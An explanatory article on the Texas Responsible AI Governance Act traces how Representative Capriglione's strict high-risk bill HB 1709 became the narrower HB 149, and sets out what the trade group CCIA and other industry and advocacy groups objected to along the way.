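# The Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association and the Texas AI law, from HB 1709 to HB 149

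## CCIA and the high-risk AI bill that Texas drafted in late 2024

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is a Texas law on the development and use of artificial intelligence. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The signed bill, House Bill 149 (HB 149), replaced HB 1709, an earlier and much stricter bill of the same name that would have placed many duties on companies that build, sell or use "high-risk" AI systems. Both bills mattered to technology companies, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other groups represent in state legislatures.

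CCIA is a non-profit trade association of technology and communications companies. It was founded in 1972, has its main office in Washington, DC, and says its members employ more than 1.6 million people. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists executives from Google, Amazon and Apple on the current board, with Amazon's as vice chairman. Broadband Breakfast's *Texas Faces Court Fight Over App-Store Rules for Minors* also names Intel as a member. Members include app store operators, according to CCIA's *Complaint* (2025) against a different Texas law, on age checks for app downloads. This is relevant to HB 1709 because even companies that only distribute an AI system would have had duties under the bill.

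CCIA's State Policy Center handles state bills and has managers for the West, South and Northeast. Its staff write comments and letters, testify, ask governors for vetoes, and publish yearly overviews of state legislation. In CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argued that a state with overly broad AI rules could put itself at a competitive disadvantage, and that developers and deployers should not be held responsible for users' harmful acts. The overview includes a table of CCIA's AI-related activity in twelve states during 2025, but Texas is not one of them. The omission doesn't prove that CCIA was silent in Texas, but evidence of its position there has to come from other CCIA documents.

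### Capriglione's draft and its models

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, sponsored both Texas bills. By the autumn of 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*, he chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus and a House select committee on AI, and he had led the passage of the state's consumer privacy law the year before. He thought Texas had waited far too long to regulate privacy and did not want the state to repeat that delay with AI. "AI threats are too serious to piecemeal a solution," he wrote in a presentation that year.

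On 28 October 2024, Capriglione emailed stakeholders a 41-page draft and asked for their comments. The draft drew on answers to a request for information that the caucus had issued in January, according to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. Capriglione said more than 300 industry experts and others had given input.

He called the result a uniquely Texan framework, though much of it followed earlier laws and bills. The law firm Goodwin (2025) later described it as resembling a cross between the Colorado AI Act and the EU AI Act. Colorado had enacted its law earlier in 2024, adapting a bill by the Connecticut senator James Maroney, who served with Capriglione on a multistate working group. The Texas draft's central duty was that companies take reasonable care that AI systems used in important decisions about people do not discriminate. MultiState's *Texas Proposal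 Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors* traced this duty to the same family of bills. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. The Texas list of banned uses follows it, and Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) counted those bans among the ways Texas would go beyond Colorado.

Capriglione filed a revised text as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 1709*, shows no action after the filing. BillTrack50's *TX HB1709* marks the bill dead on 2 June 2025, by which time HB 149 had replaced it.

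### Which systems and companies HB 1709 covered

Most of the bill depended on two definitions. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as filed, defines a "consequential decision" as one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to any of thirteen things, or on their cost or terms. The thirteen include jobs, education, housing, insurance, health care, financial services, voting, sentencing and parole. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a "substantial factor" in such a decision. A factor is substantial if the decision-maker considers it, it is likely to alter the outcome, and it weighs more heavily than any other factor.

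The last condition is the hardest to meet. A lender might give an AI score 40 percent of the weight in a loan decision, and income and payment history 30 percent each. The score outweighs each of the other factors, so the system is high-risk if the score is likely to change the result. If the score counted for 30 percent and income for 40, the system would not be high-risk, even though it may still decide many borderline applications.

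Capriglione also excluded a list of everyday technologies, from spreadsheets and spam filters to fraud detection, unless they are themselves a substantial factor in a consequential decision. (This exclusion does almost no work. A tool that is not a substantial factor falls outside the definition anyway.)

The bill defines a "consumer" as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context and excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Yet it lists employment among the consequential decisions. A job applicant whom an AI system screens out is arguably acting in an employment context, so the bill might not have protected her, and a court would have had to decide whether it did.

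The chapter exempted small businesses, as the US Small Business Administration defines them, from all its provisions, including its bans on certain uses. It also exempted developers of open-source systems if no one was deploying the system as a high-risk one. These developers had to publish the system's architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and take reasonable steps to prevent high-risk use without substantial modification.

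### What companies would have had to do

Under HB 1709, the developers who build an AI system, the distributors who make it available, and the deployers who use it would all have owed consumers the same basic duty: reasonable care to protect them from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is a negligence standard, so a company can violate it without intending harm. Under an intent standard, a company is liable only if it meant to cause the prohibited result.

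Capriglione's bill defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that an AI system creates when deployed and that is unlawful under existing state or federal law. Under this wording, the bill made no new category of discrimination illegal. Whether it covered disparate impact (a worse outcome for a protected group, regardless of intent) would have depended on the existing law that applied. Federal employment law, for example, forbids some disparate impacts.

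A company that carried out its specific duties earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so in practice the paperwork was the heart of the bill. It began with the developer. Before handing a high-risk system to a deployer, the developer had to supply a written "High-Risk Report" covering:

- how the deployer should and should not use the system
- known limitations that could lead to discrimination, and the system's performance on measures such as accuracy and reliability, taken from guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency
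- known or foreseeable risks of discrimination
- the type of training data, in summary
- how the developer had vetted that data for bias
- principles, processes and personnel for the deployer's own risk policy

The bill gave developers 30 days after a substantial modification to make the necessary updates available. It also required developers and deployers to each have a written risk management policy before deployment.

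The deployer then had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment set out the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them, monitoring after launch, and cybersecurity measures. Deployers had to keep these records for at least three years after the final deployment. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a reasonably similar assessment done for another law counted.

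The draft bill would have required that consumers receive a notice before or during any interaction with a high-risk system intended to interact with them. The notice had to disclose that they were interacting with AI, what decision the system might make or influence, which factors it would consider, and how its human and automated components worked together. It was required even when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person, though a link to a web page was enough. Consumers could also appeal a consequential decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and demand a clear explanation of the system's role. Capriglione's draft did not specify who would hear the appeal.

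Orrick thought the draft would make Texas the first state to hold distributors of AI systems to reasonable care. The draft defined a distributor as anyone other than the developer who makes an AI system available in the market for a commercial purpose, which on a plain reading could include an app store. A distributor with reason to know that a high-risk system broke the rules would have to withdraw, disable or recall it at once and tell the developer. A distributor that put its own name on a system already on the market, or substantially modified it, would take on all the duties of a developer. Online services and social media platforms would also have to require advertisers to agree to terms against deploying high-risk AI on the service that could expose users to discrimination or to a banned use.

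### Banned uses and the sandbox

The bans applied to any AI system, high-risk or not. Capriglione prohibited:

- subliminal or deceptive manipulation likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behavior or personal traits
- identifying specific individuals with systems built on biometric data and on images gathered from the internet
- inferring sensitive attributes, such as race or political opinions, from biometric data
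- exploiting traits such as age or disability to distort a person's behavior harmfully
- producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

These bans did not all require intent. The social scoring ban required an intent to determine a score. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting personal traits covered any system with either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so a company could violate them by accident. The last ban was broader still, covering any system "capable of producing" the unlawful images, which would make compliance hard for the maker of a general-purpose image generator.

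The bill included a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test products for a limited time with some rules suspended. Participants could stay for up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause, and had to send the state quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback. The sandbox lifted the chapter's duties only for research, training, testing and other work before deployment, and the bill's bans applied throughout.

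### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could sue under HB 1709. He could demand a company's risk policy and impact assessments, but he had to give 30 days' notice of the alleged violation before going to court. A developer or deployer could avoid the suit by fixing the problem within this cure period, documenting the fix and changing its internal policies where necessary. Otherwise it faced fines of $50,000 to $100,000 for each uncured violation, $80,000 to $200,000 if the violation involved a banned use or could not be cured, and up to $40,000 a day for continuing the violation. State agencies could separately suspend or revoke the licenses of people who broke the bans.

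The filed bill included no private right of action, so individuals could not have sued under it. It would also have preempted local law, barring Texas cities and counties from making their own rules on the use of high-risk AI.

### What changed between October and December

The October text, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had the same basic structure. It differed in its definitions and numbers, and some of the differences were large.

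| Provision | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 as filed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test for "high-risk" | "Contributing factor" in a decision | "Substantial factor" in a decision |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful "differential treatment or impact" | Unlawful discrimination; no mention of impact |
| Consumer | Any Texas resident | Not in a commercial or employment context |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year |
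| Human oversight | Deployers must assign trained overseers | No such duty |
| Deployer's report of discrimination | Within 10 days, even if only likely | As soon as practicable, once it has occurred |
| Emotion recognition | Banned without express consent | No ban |
| Private lawsuits | Allowed over banned uses, for court orders but not damages | None |
| Fine per uncured ordinary violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 |
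| Fine per banned use | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |

The first row matters most. The October draft defined a contributing factor as any factor intended for consideration, "solely or with other criteria". In the lending example, an AI score with 5 percent of the weight would have made the system high-risk under that definition, while under HB 1709 the score would have had to outweigh everything else.

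Some commentary lagged behind changes to the bill. Orrick's summary of 23 January 2025, a month after the filing, still describes the contributing-factor test and the private right of action. Meyer (2025) had quoted the new "substantial factor" wording two weeks earlier in the Fortune article *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*. Criticism of "TRAIGA" from that winter may therefore address provisions that Capriglione had already dropped.

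Most of his changes eased the burden on companies, but some added to it. The fine for an uncured ordinary violation rose tenfold, and the attorney general gained the power to demand impact assessments as well as risk policies. In the October draft, the state AI council's main role was to advise agencies. The filed bill also assigned it to investigate possible regulatory capture, including "undue influence by technology companies".

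## What CCIA objected to in the high-risk approach

CCIA does not appear to have published any comment on Capriglione's October draft or on HB 1709. It objected to bills of this design in other states, most fully in comments sent to a Connecticut committee on 29 February 2024 (CCIA, 2024). Those comments addressed Senator Maroney's SB 2, which Colorado adapted and Texas then borrowed from. They are therefore a fair guide to what CCIA would have disliked in Texas, but they predate the Texas draft by eight months and state a general position.

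CCIA said less in the months around the filing of HB 1709. On 9 December 2024, two weeks before the filing, CCIA (2024) released an overview of that year's state AI bills and warned against rules that are too broad or inconsistent. Similar bills came before two other legislatures that winter, a new SB 2 in Connecticut and HB 2094 in Virginia. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill in March 2025. Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, described it as a "similar companion" to HB 1709. The activity table in CCIA's 2025 overview lists neither bill, and its Virginia entry covers only digital replicas and AI transparency.

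CCIA disputed how high-risk AI bills define risky uses and whom they hold responsible, but it did not oppose regulating such uses. It told the Connecticut committee that it appreciated the bill's risk-based approach, and in the December release its senior counsel, Joshua Landau, urged lawmakers to prioritize "frameworks that tackle high-risk uses" while protecting innovation. In February 2026, Mann, CCIA's policy manager for the South, opposed a later Virginia bill partly because he found the state's approach "insufficiently risk-based" (Mann, 2026).

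Capriglione defended HB 1709 in general terms. Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence* quotes his press release, which said the bill would let Texas "embrace innovation while safeguarding public trust". The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, gave more detailed replies in *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025).

### Broad definitions

CCIA told the Connecticut committee that businesses use AI for everything from spell-checking and filtering to credit scoring and generative models. It asked for a tailored definition that would reduce vagueness without hindering development, but proposed no wording.

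Those examples pose little problem for HB 1709. The bill excludes spell-checking, spam filtering, and chatbots that only answer questions or give customer-service recommendations, provided the chatbots' terms of use prohibit discriminatory or harmful content. It covers credit scoring only when the score is a substantial factor in a lending decision, which is the sort of use Capriglione wanted to regulate. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the definition was too narrow. He told Meyer that companies could ignore the law by having a human rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

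CCIA's complaint is stronger against other parts of the bill. Capriglione defined a developer to include anyone who "substantially or intentionally modifies" an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk. Most developer duties applied only to high-risk systems, but the bill required developers to keep detailed records of the data used to train any generative AI system. Read literally, this requirement covered a large retailer that fine-tuned a model to write product descriptions. Meyer noted that it appears to go beyond the EU's AI Act, which requires only summaries. The bill also required courts to construe the chapter broadly to promote its purposes, so they might have resolved some doubts against companies.

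### Liability for what users do

In its Connecticut comments, CCIA called for liability only for those who "intentionally deceive, harm, or commit otherwise illegal acts". It argued that a user could hurt someone with an AI system without the knowledge of the developer who built it or the deployer who applied it to a task. CCIA also asked for an explicit carve-out so that developers and deployers of general-purpose AI would not be liable for users' actions if they had met the bill's own requirements. It pointed to a Utah bill, SB 131, as a model. This request was narrower than the demand for intent, because a company that neglected its duties could still have been liable without meaning any harm.

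HB 1709 had no such carve-out, and its main duties did not depend on intent, but parts of it had a similar effect. A developer's duty of care covered only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system, so it did not extend to every misuse by a customer. If a bank turned a general-purpose chatbot into a loan screener, the bank took on a developer's duties, though the bill did not say whether the original developer was then free of them. The presumption of reasonable care also helped companies that complied, but the attorney general could rebut it, so CCIA's carve-out would have given firmer protection.

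The ban on systems capable of producing unlawful sexual images was a bigger problem for developers because it made them answerable for images that no user had yet made. CCIA's 2025 overview argues instead that deepfake laws should target the individuals who misuse the technology. Scherer, who largely supported HB 1709, also thought the ban raised free-speech concerns.

The October draft required online platforms to make a commercially reasonable effort to stop advertisers from deploying non-compliant systems, while the filed bill required only that advertisers agree to terms. The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), which lobbies on business liability, considered the change a slight improvement but warned that platforms could still face negligence suits and that their only real protection was to refuse advertising that deploys AI. CCIA members such as Google and Amazon sell a great deal of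 advertising, but CCIA may not have shared TCJL's view.

The Transparency Coalition argued that large developers were pushing all potential liability for errors and discrimination onto the smaller companies that use their systems, and that HB 1709 would restore a balance. The bill's text gives this argument some support, since it required developers to give deployers the information they needed for their impact assessments. However, the smallest deployers would have gained little because the bill exempted them.

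CCIA also opposes private rights of action, and in 2025 it worked to remove one from a New Hampshire chatbot bill. The Texas draft included a limited private right of action, which Capriglione dropped before filing the bill. According to TCJL, every business group that responded to the draft had asked him to drop it. The Insurance Council of Texas sent him comments, but there is no sign that CCIA did.

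### Overlap with discrimination law

In May 2024, after Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, CCIA and fifteen other organizations sent him a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They argued that employment, anti-discrimination and defamation laws already protect people, whatever technology a company uses. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded by companies including Alphabet and Microsoft, applied the same argument to Texas. She told Meyer that HB 1709 would "effectively add a third layer of regulation" to federal and state law.

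Capriglione had conceded part of this by covering only discrimination that was already unlawful. His bill added duties meant to prevent it, so the state could fine a company for a missing assessment even if nobody had suffered discrimination. Whether those duties were wasteful duplication depends on how well existing law works against biased AI. A rejected applicant often does not know that an AI system scored her or how it scored other people, which makes it hard for her to sue. Notices and records would have helped applicants find this out.

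The Transparency Coalition answered differently, saying that current laws focus on intentional discrimination, while an automated tool can have a disparate impact that nobody intended. That argument does not match HB 1709 very well, because the bill covered disparate impact only where existing law already did. The Coalition also suggested that the bill would help people who lose out because of a rural ZIP code or a credit score. Neither is ordinarily a protected classification, so the bill would have helped them only if using these factors also amounted to unlawful discrimination on another ground, such as race.

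### The cost of compliance

CCIA has often argued that compliance would be costly, but without giving figures. In the December 2024 release, it warned of "costly compliance burdens". In August 2025, when CCIA (2025) backed a bill to delay Colorado's law, its policy manager for the West, Aodhan Downey, said the law would have placed "an immense burden" on all businesses in the state. Another technology group, Chamber of Progress, estimated that Connecticut's 2025 bill would cost about $224 million, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025). That estimate does not apply directly to Texas, which has a much larger economy and whose bill had different exemptions.

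The most obvious burden was recurring paperwork. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued that developers modify frontier language models almost monthly, so companies would constantly be updating their compliance documents. He overstated what HB 1709 required, because a modification counted as substantial only if it was a deliberate change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". Many routine updates would not have met that test, although a careful company would have had to check each one.

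Capriglione's bill also let companies redact trade secrets, and it exempted a developer that deployed its own high-risk system from the impact assessment unless the developer also supplied the system to an unaffiliated company. That exemption would have covered a large technology company that screened job applicants with its own software, and several CCIA members are large enough to build such software.

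The Transparency Coalition replied that record-keeping is a normal part of business and that companies "already keep logs of the information required". It offered no evidence for this. The claim is plausible for some technical records but much less so for the deployer's annual assessment, which many companies would have had to write from scratch.

It defended the fines of up to $200,000 per violation by pointing to technology companies with annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But for a company with $200 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is one-millionth of that revenue. The fines would have deterred such a company only if violations were numerous or long-lasting. At the top daily rate of $40,000, a violation that continued for a year would cost $14.6 million. The bill did not say whether one faulty system counted as a single violation or as one for each person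 affected, which could have greatly changed the total.

### Conflicting state rules

In its December 2024 release, CCIA asked for state rules that align with federal frameworks. In a later one-page summary, *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), it warned that a patchwork of state approaches could threaten the national digital economy. *Recapping the State-Level AI Policy Boom in 2024*, on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, applied CCIA's argument about competitive disadvantage to safety bills in Connecticut, Colorado and California.

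HB 1709 would have preempted local rules, but it could not prevent conflicts with other states' laws. Capriglione did use federal guidance for performance metrics and risk policies, which was close to what CCIA had asked for. He also accepted similar assessments done for other laws, which would have saved companies some duplicate work. The bill's duties on distributors and long list of bans would still have made Texas law different from Colorado's.

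The Transparency Coalition answered that Congress had shown little ability to act, and that states were writing their bills to match one another. The joint Colorado letter suggests that matching bills would not have satisfied industry. CCIA and its co-signatories called the attempt to pass the same bill in Connecticut and Colorado "valiant", but complained that it had made the process confusing. They said the failure of Connecticut's bill left Colorado at "a unique disadvantage". A similar law in Texas would have reduced that disadvantage without resolving their objections to what the Colorado law required.

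### How other critics differed from CCIA

The free-market groups that wrote to Texas legislators about the October draft opposed it more fundamentally than CCIA did. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, has 24 signatories, mostly from think tanks and taxpayer groups, and CCIA is not among them. The signatories wanted a minimal framework for applying current laws to AI "rather than adding more laws", and recommended Utah's light-touch approach. CCIA had also cited Utah, but only as a model for its carve-out within a risk-based law.

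The letter also argued that compliance costs would hurt small businesses and so favor "Big Tech", a surprising argument from an association with Google, Amazon and Apple on its board. The argument is also weak because HB 1709 exempted small businesses, though companies just above the size limit could still have struggled. The letter's objection about open-source AI was stronger. HB 1709's open-source exemption required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent high-risk use of the unmodified system. That is difficult with a general language model because a user may need only a written instruction to make it rank loan applications.

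The critics Meyer quoted were harsher than CCIA. Omaar thought measures this broad, if needed at all, belonged at the federal level. Ball predicted "mass censorship of generative AI" and saw the bill as an example of European regulation spreading by institutional momentum.

NetChoice, another technology trade association, was much milder at first. Its *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*, published the week Capriglione released his draft, called the draft "a good start" with "a few concerning provisions". NetChoice argued, as CCIA had in Colorado, that existing laws against discrimination already apply to people who use AI. It proposed clarifying that AI-manipulated images exploiting minors are illegal under existing statutes, and extending the state's privacy law to identifiable deepfakes shared with intent to harm. Both proposals would punish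 the person who misuses AI, as CCIA also preferred, without requiring companies to assess high-risk systems.

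## The rewrite as HB 149 and who spoke on it in the 2025 session

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025, the deadline for new bills that session. It went the same day to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which he chaired.

He kept the old bill's name but dropped most of its requirements for private companies. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) pointed out that the new text did not mention high-risk systems and required no impact assessments. Only government agencies had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, and the bans on social scoring and biometric identification also applied only to government. The new bill replaced the duty of reasonable care against discrimination with a ban on developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Disparate impact alone could not prove that intent. To fine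 a lender under this ban, the state would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, whereas the old bill would have let it fine a lender just for a missing assessment.

HB 149 kept some of HB 1709, including the sandbox and a consumer's right to appeal harmful AI decisions. Capriglione also kept a presumption that companies had used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer required it. The cure period doubled to 60 days, and the fine for an uncured ordinary violation fell to between $10,000 and $12,000, but the maximum for the worst violations stayed at $200,000. HB 149 dropped the exemption for small businesses, so in that respect it reached further than HB 1709.

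### The rule on political speech

Unlike HB 1709, the filed bill also regulated how online platforms treat political speech. It barred any "interactive computer service", a term that covers social media platforms, from using AI to block, ban, demonetize, "de-boost" or otherwise discriminate against users because of their political speech. It also barred platforms from using AI to alter posts in order to censor such speech, even if a human oversaw the process. The bill made exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and intellectual property violations, but not for lawful hate speech. A platform whose AI removed a racist post might therefore have had to argue in court that the post was not political.

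Texas had tried something similar in HB 20, a 2021 law that barred large platforms from moderating content based on viewpoint. NetChoice and CCIA sued together to block it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, but reasoned that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices about their feeds. The lawsuit gave CCIA an interest in this part of HB 149, though it is not evidence of what CCIA thought of the bill.

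NetChoice did state a position in testimony to the House committee. It called a few parts of HB 149 unobjectionable, such as the limits on government use, but said the bill tried to re-litigate HB 20. It also objected that an unclear definition of "intent" would make developers and deployers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted, and that Texas would be adding to a patchwork of state laws while the Trump administration was still working on a federal policy. The filed bill did not in fact define intent. A developer whose chatbot is tricked into giving criminal advice ordinarily did not intend to give it, but the developer could not be certain that a court would agree.

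NetChoice had been far milder about the much stricter October draft, and the political speech rule probably explains most of its change of tone.

Americans for Prosperity had a similar complaint. Its analyst Czerniawski thanked Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and for focusing on government use of AI, then asked the committee not to advance the bill in its current form. He argued that the political speech rule directly conflicted with *Moody* and that taxpayers would have to pay to defend it. He preferred Utah's sandbox and the "right to compute" proposals in New Hampshire and Montana. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute was more welcoming, calling the rewrite "a sensible course correction", but he said its content moderation rules were still a concern.

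### Why Capriglione dropped HB 1709

Capriglione did not immediately respond when a reporter asked him about the rewrite, according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. Spencer Ward, who directed the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, answered that the new bill was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" of the past few months. A month earlier, Capriglione had defended HB 1709, telling the same outlet that there were "valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability". In April he described HB 149 to NY1 (2025) as "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and the risks of AI, which does not explain why he gave up on HB 1709.

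Observers mostly attributed the rewrite to industry pressure. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* attributed it to criticism from business and free-market groups, and MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) said that industry pushback eventually led Capriglione to abandon HB 1709. This is very plausible, since Ward mentioned stakeholder input and Czerniawski said that several groups, including his own, had flagged the provisions that Capriglione removed. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that supported HB 149, said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) that the bill "provides what the industry has asked for". None of them said which companies or associations had been persuasive, so there is no basis for crediting CCIA in particular.

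The change of federal administration is a weaker explanation. Pluribus News thought that President Trump's relatively hands-off approach had given the critics' arguments more weight. But Capriglione filed HB 1709 seven weeks after Trump won the election, so the result alone had not deterred him. The administration's policy, which took shape from January, may have mattered more.

Governor Youngkin vetoed Virginia's similar bill after HB 149 was filed, so the veto cannot have prompted the rewrite unless Capriglione expected it. The Virginia bill was still awaiting Youngkin's signature when Pluribus News reported on HB 149 the week after its filing. On 26 March, Czerniawski told the committee that Youngkin had just vetoed it. US Senator Ted Cruz's criticism of the original Texas bill as "heavy-handed" also came too late to prompt the rewrite. Privacy Daily's *Texas Senate Passes Responsible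 AI Governance Measure* (2025) dates it to 7 April. The veto and Cruz's criticism may both have discouraged any return to HB 1709.

### How the text changed between March and May

The House committee approved a substitute on 2 April, and the Senate Business and Commerce Committee reported its own on 21 May. The table shows the main differences.

| Provision | Filed bill, 14 March | House substitute, April | Senate substitute, 21 May |
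| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political speech on platforms | No AI-driven restriction of users over political speech | Intentional acts only; breaches of terms of service exempt | Gone, after a House floor amendment |
| Insurers and the discrimination ban | Covered | Exempt when providing insurance under existing discrimination rules | Same as House |
| Banks and the discrimination ban | Covered | Covered | Compliant if they follow all banking laws |
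| Consumer's right to appeal AI decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Private lawsuits | Not mentioned | Expressly barred | Expressly barred |
| Misuse of a system by someone else | No specific defense | Company not liable | Company not liable |
| Definition of AI | Machine learning and related technologies | Much the same | Any machine-based system that infers outputs from its inputs |

The House committee first tried to repair the political speech rule in Capriglione's bill. Its substitute exempted speech that violated a developer's or deployer's published terms of service, which would have left the rule with almost no effect because platforms write their own terms. The substitute also forbade using AI on a platform to intentionally "block, ban, remove" or otherwise limit an individual, but carelessly failed to repeat that the reason had to be political. Read literally, it covered the removal of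 a spammer, unless the terms of service prohibited spam.

On 22 April Capriglione offered a floor amendment that replaced the whole section, and the House adopted it by 147 votes to none. The new section, in the Texas Legislature's published text, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the sole intent" of infringing rights guaranteed by the US Constitution. This is very hard to violate, because a company that suppressed political posts partly to please its advertisers, for example, would not have had that sole intent.

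After the change, TCJL's summary of the Senate substitute still listed the old rule, and on 23 May the Tribune still reported that the bill would restrict the use of AI to limit access to political content.

The House committee added a defense for misuse by others, which addressed much of NetChoice's concern about user prompts. Even TCJL wrote that the substitute had unquestionably improved the enforcement sections, citing the explicit bar on private lawsuits and stronger protections for defendants acting in good faith.

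Ten House members voted against the bill on 22 April. One of them, the Republican Brian Harrison, called it "hyper regulatory" and feared that it would help China. The next day, after another amendment by Capriglione, the House passed it 146 to 3, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).

A week after the Insurance Council of Texas testified, the House substitute exempted insurers and developers of the AI systems that insurers use from the discrimination ban. The Senate committee added an exemption from the same ban for federally insured banks. Insurers and banks still had to obey the other bans. A bank qualifies for its exemption only if it complies with "all federal and state banking laws and regulations", so on a literal reading it could lose the exemption over a violation unrelated to discrimination.

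TCJL complained that other heavily regulated businesses, such as utilities and manufacturers, had no similar relief. It also expected the attorney general to bring "one-off lawsuits" instead of developing clear rules. It gave the hypothetical example of an employer sued for violating an applicant's First Amendment rights after its AI system rejected the applicant for belonging to a group with opposing beliefs. The example is not convincing, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. The worry about an attorney general with political ambitions and no clear rules to follow is more reasonable.

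The Senate committee's substitute for Capriglione's bill used a definition of AI that closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act, which is surprising because supporters praised the bill for turning away from Europe. The substitute also added exemptions from Texas's existing biometric privacy law for AI used against fraud, identity theft and other crimes, cut the proposed AI council from ten members to seven, and removed the council's two seats for legislators.

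One of the committee's changes in the Senate substitute closely resembles a public comment that Nora Cox of the Texas e-Health Alliance made in March. She objected to the bill's wording on disclosure in health care and proposed that patients or their personal representatives receive the notice by the date of the first service, or as soon as practicable after an emergency.

Senator Charles Schwertner, who chaired the committee and sponsored the bill in the Senate, added three floor amendments on 23 May. They exempted hospital districts and institutions of higher education, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025). The Senate then passed the bill 31 to 0, according to LegiScan, although Privacy Daily reported 30 to 1. The House agreed to the Senate's changes 121 to 17 on 30 May, which sent the bill to the governor.

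### Who spoke at the hearings

Texas witnesses register as for a bill, against it, or "on" it, which means neither. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the House hearing of 26 March has seven people testifying:

- **For:** David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, Tanner Jones of the advocacy group Cicero Action, and one private individual
- **Against:** James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity
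- **On:** Renzo Soto of TechNet, a technology trade association; Glenn Hamer of the Texas Association of Business; and Albert Betts of the Insurance Council of Texas

At the Senate hearing on 1 May, nobody testified or registered against the bill. According to the Texas Legislature's list, Dunmoyer and a private individual testified for it. Soto and Hamer again testified "on" it, as did Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, a public-interest group, and a representative of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Americans for Prosperity registered "on" the bill without testifying. The most likely reason it moved from opposition to neutrality is that the House had removed the political speech rule, its main objection in March.

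The lists do not record what anyone argued. According to Texas Scorecard, Hamer told the senators that Texas was already becoming a world leader in AI. That leaves his association's view of the bill unclear. Baddour did not necessarily oppose the bill, but she worried that harmful practices in the sandbox would be hard to spot in time, and suggested letting the AI council examine participants.

The Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025) adds comments from three organizations and one individual. The Insights Association, which represents market research companies, supported the bill as "a sensible, measured approach", although it would have preferred federal regulation. The Texas e-Health Alliance was neutral. The Business Software Alliance took no side in its short comment, but asked the committee to consider how the list of banned uses would affect business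 software companies and promised to send details in writing.

### CCIA's absence from the record

CCIA did not testify or register at either hearing on HB 149, according to the witness lists, and the House's compilation of comments includes none from it. Two weeks after the Senate hearing, Megan Stokes of CCIA testified in Austin against HB 186, a bill to keep children off social media. The Texas Legislature's witness list gives her location as Washington, DC, so distance does not explain CCIA's absence from the HB 149 hearings. Since CCIA was willing to oppose a Texas bill in public that spring, its absence suggests that HB 149 was a lower priority, or that CCIA found it tolerable or preferred to work in private.

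CCIA's absence from these records does not prove that it was silent. NetChoice says it submitted testimony to the House committee, yet NetChoice appears in neither the witness list nor the compilation. The compilation also lacks the details that the Business Software Alliance promised. CCIA could have written to the committee, met with Capriglione's staff or lobbied individual members without appearing in these records. The records also do not show what CCIA's member companies wanted, since a large technology company often belongs to several trade associations and can leave public testimony to another one.

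## Which objections the enacted law met

CCIA made its objections in other states and mostly before HB 149 existed, so we can judge how far Texas met them only from the law's text. The table compares them with the enacted version, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*. Most come from CCIA's 2024 comments in Connecticut and its other general statements. The last comes from CCIA's *SB 482* (2026), a letter Tom Mann sent to the Florida Senate on 9 January 2026, eight days after HB 149 took effect.

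| CCIA's objection | What HB 149 provides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
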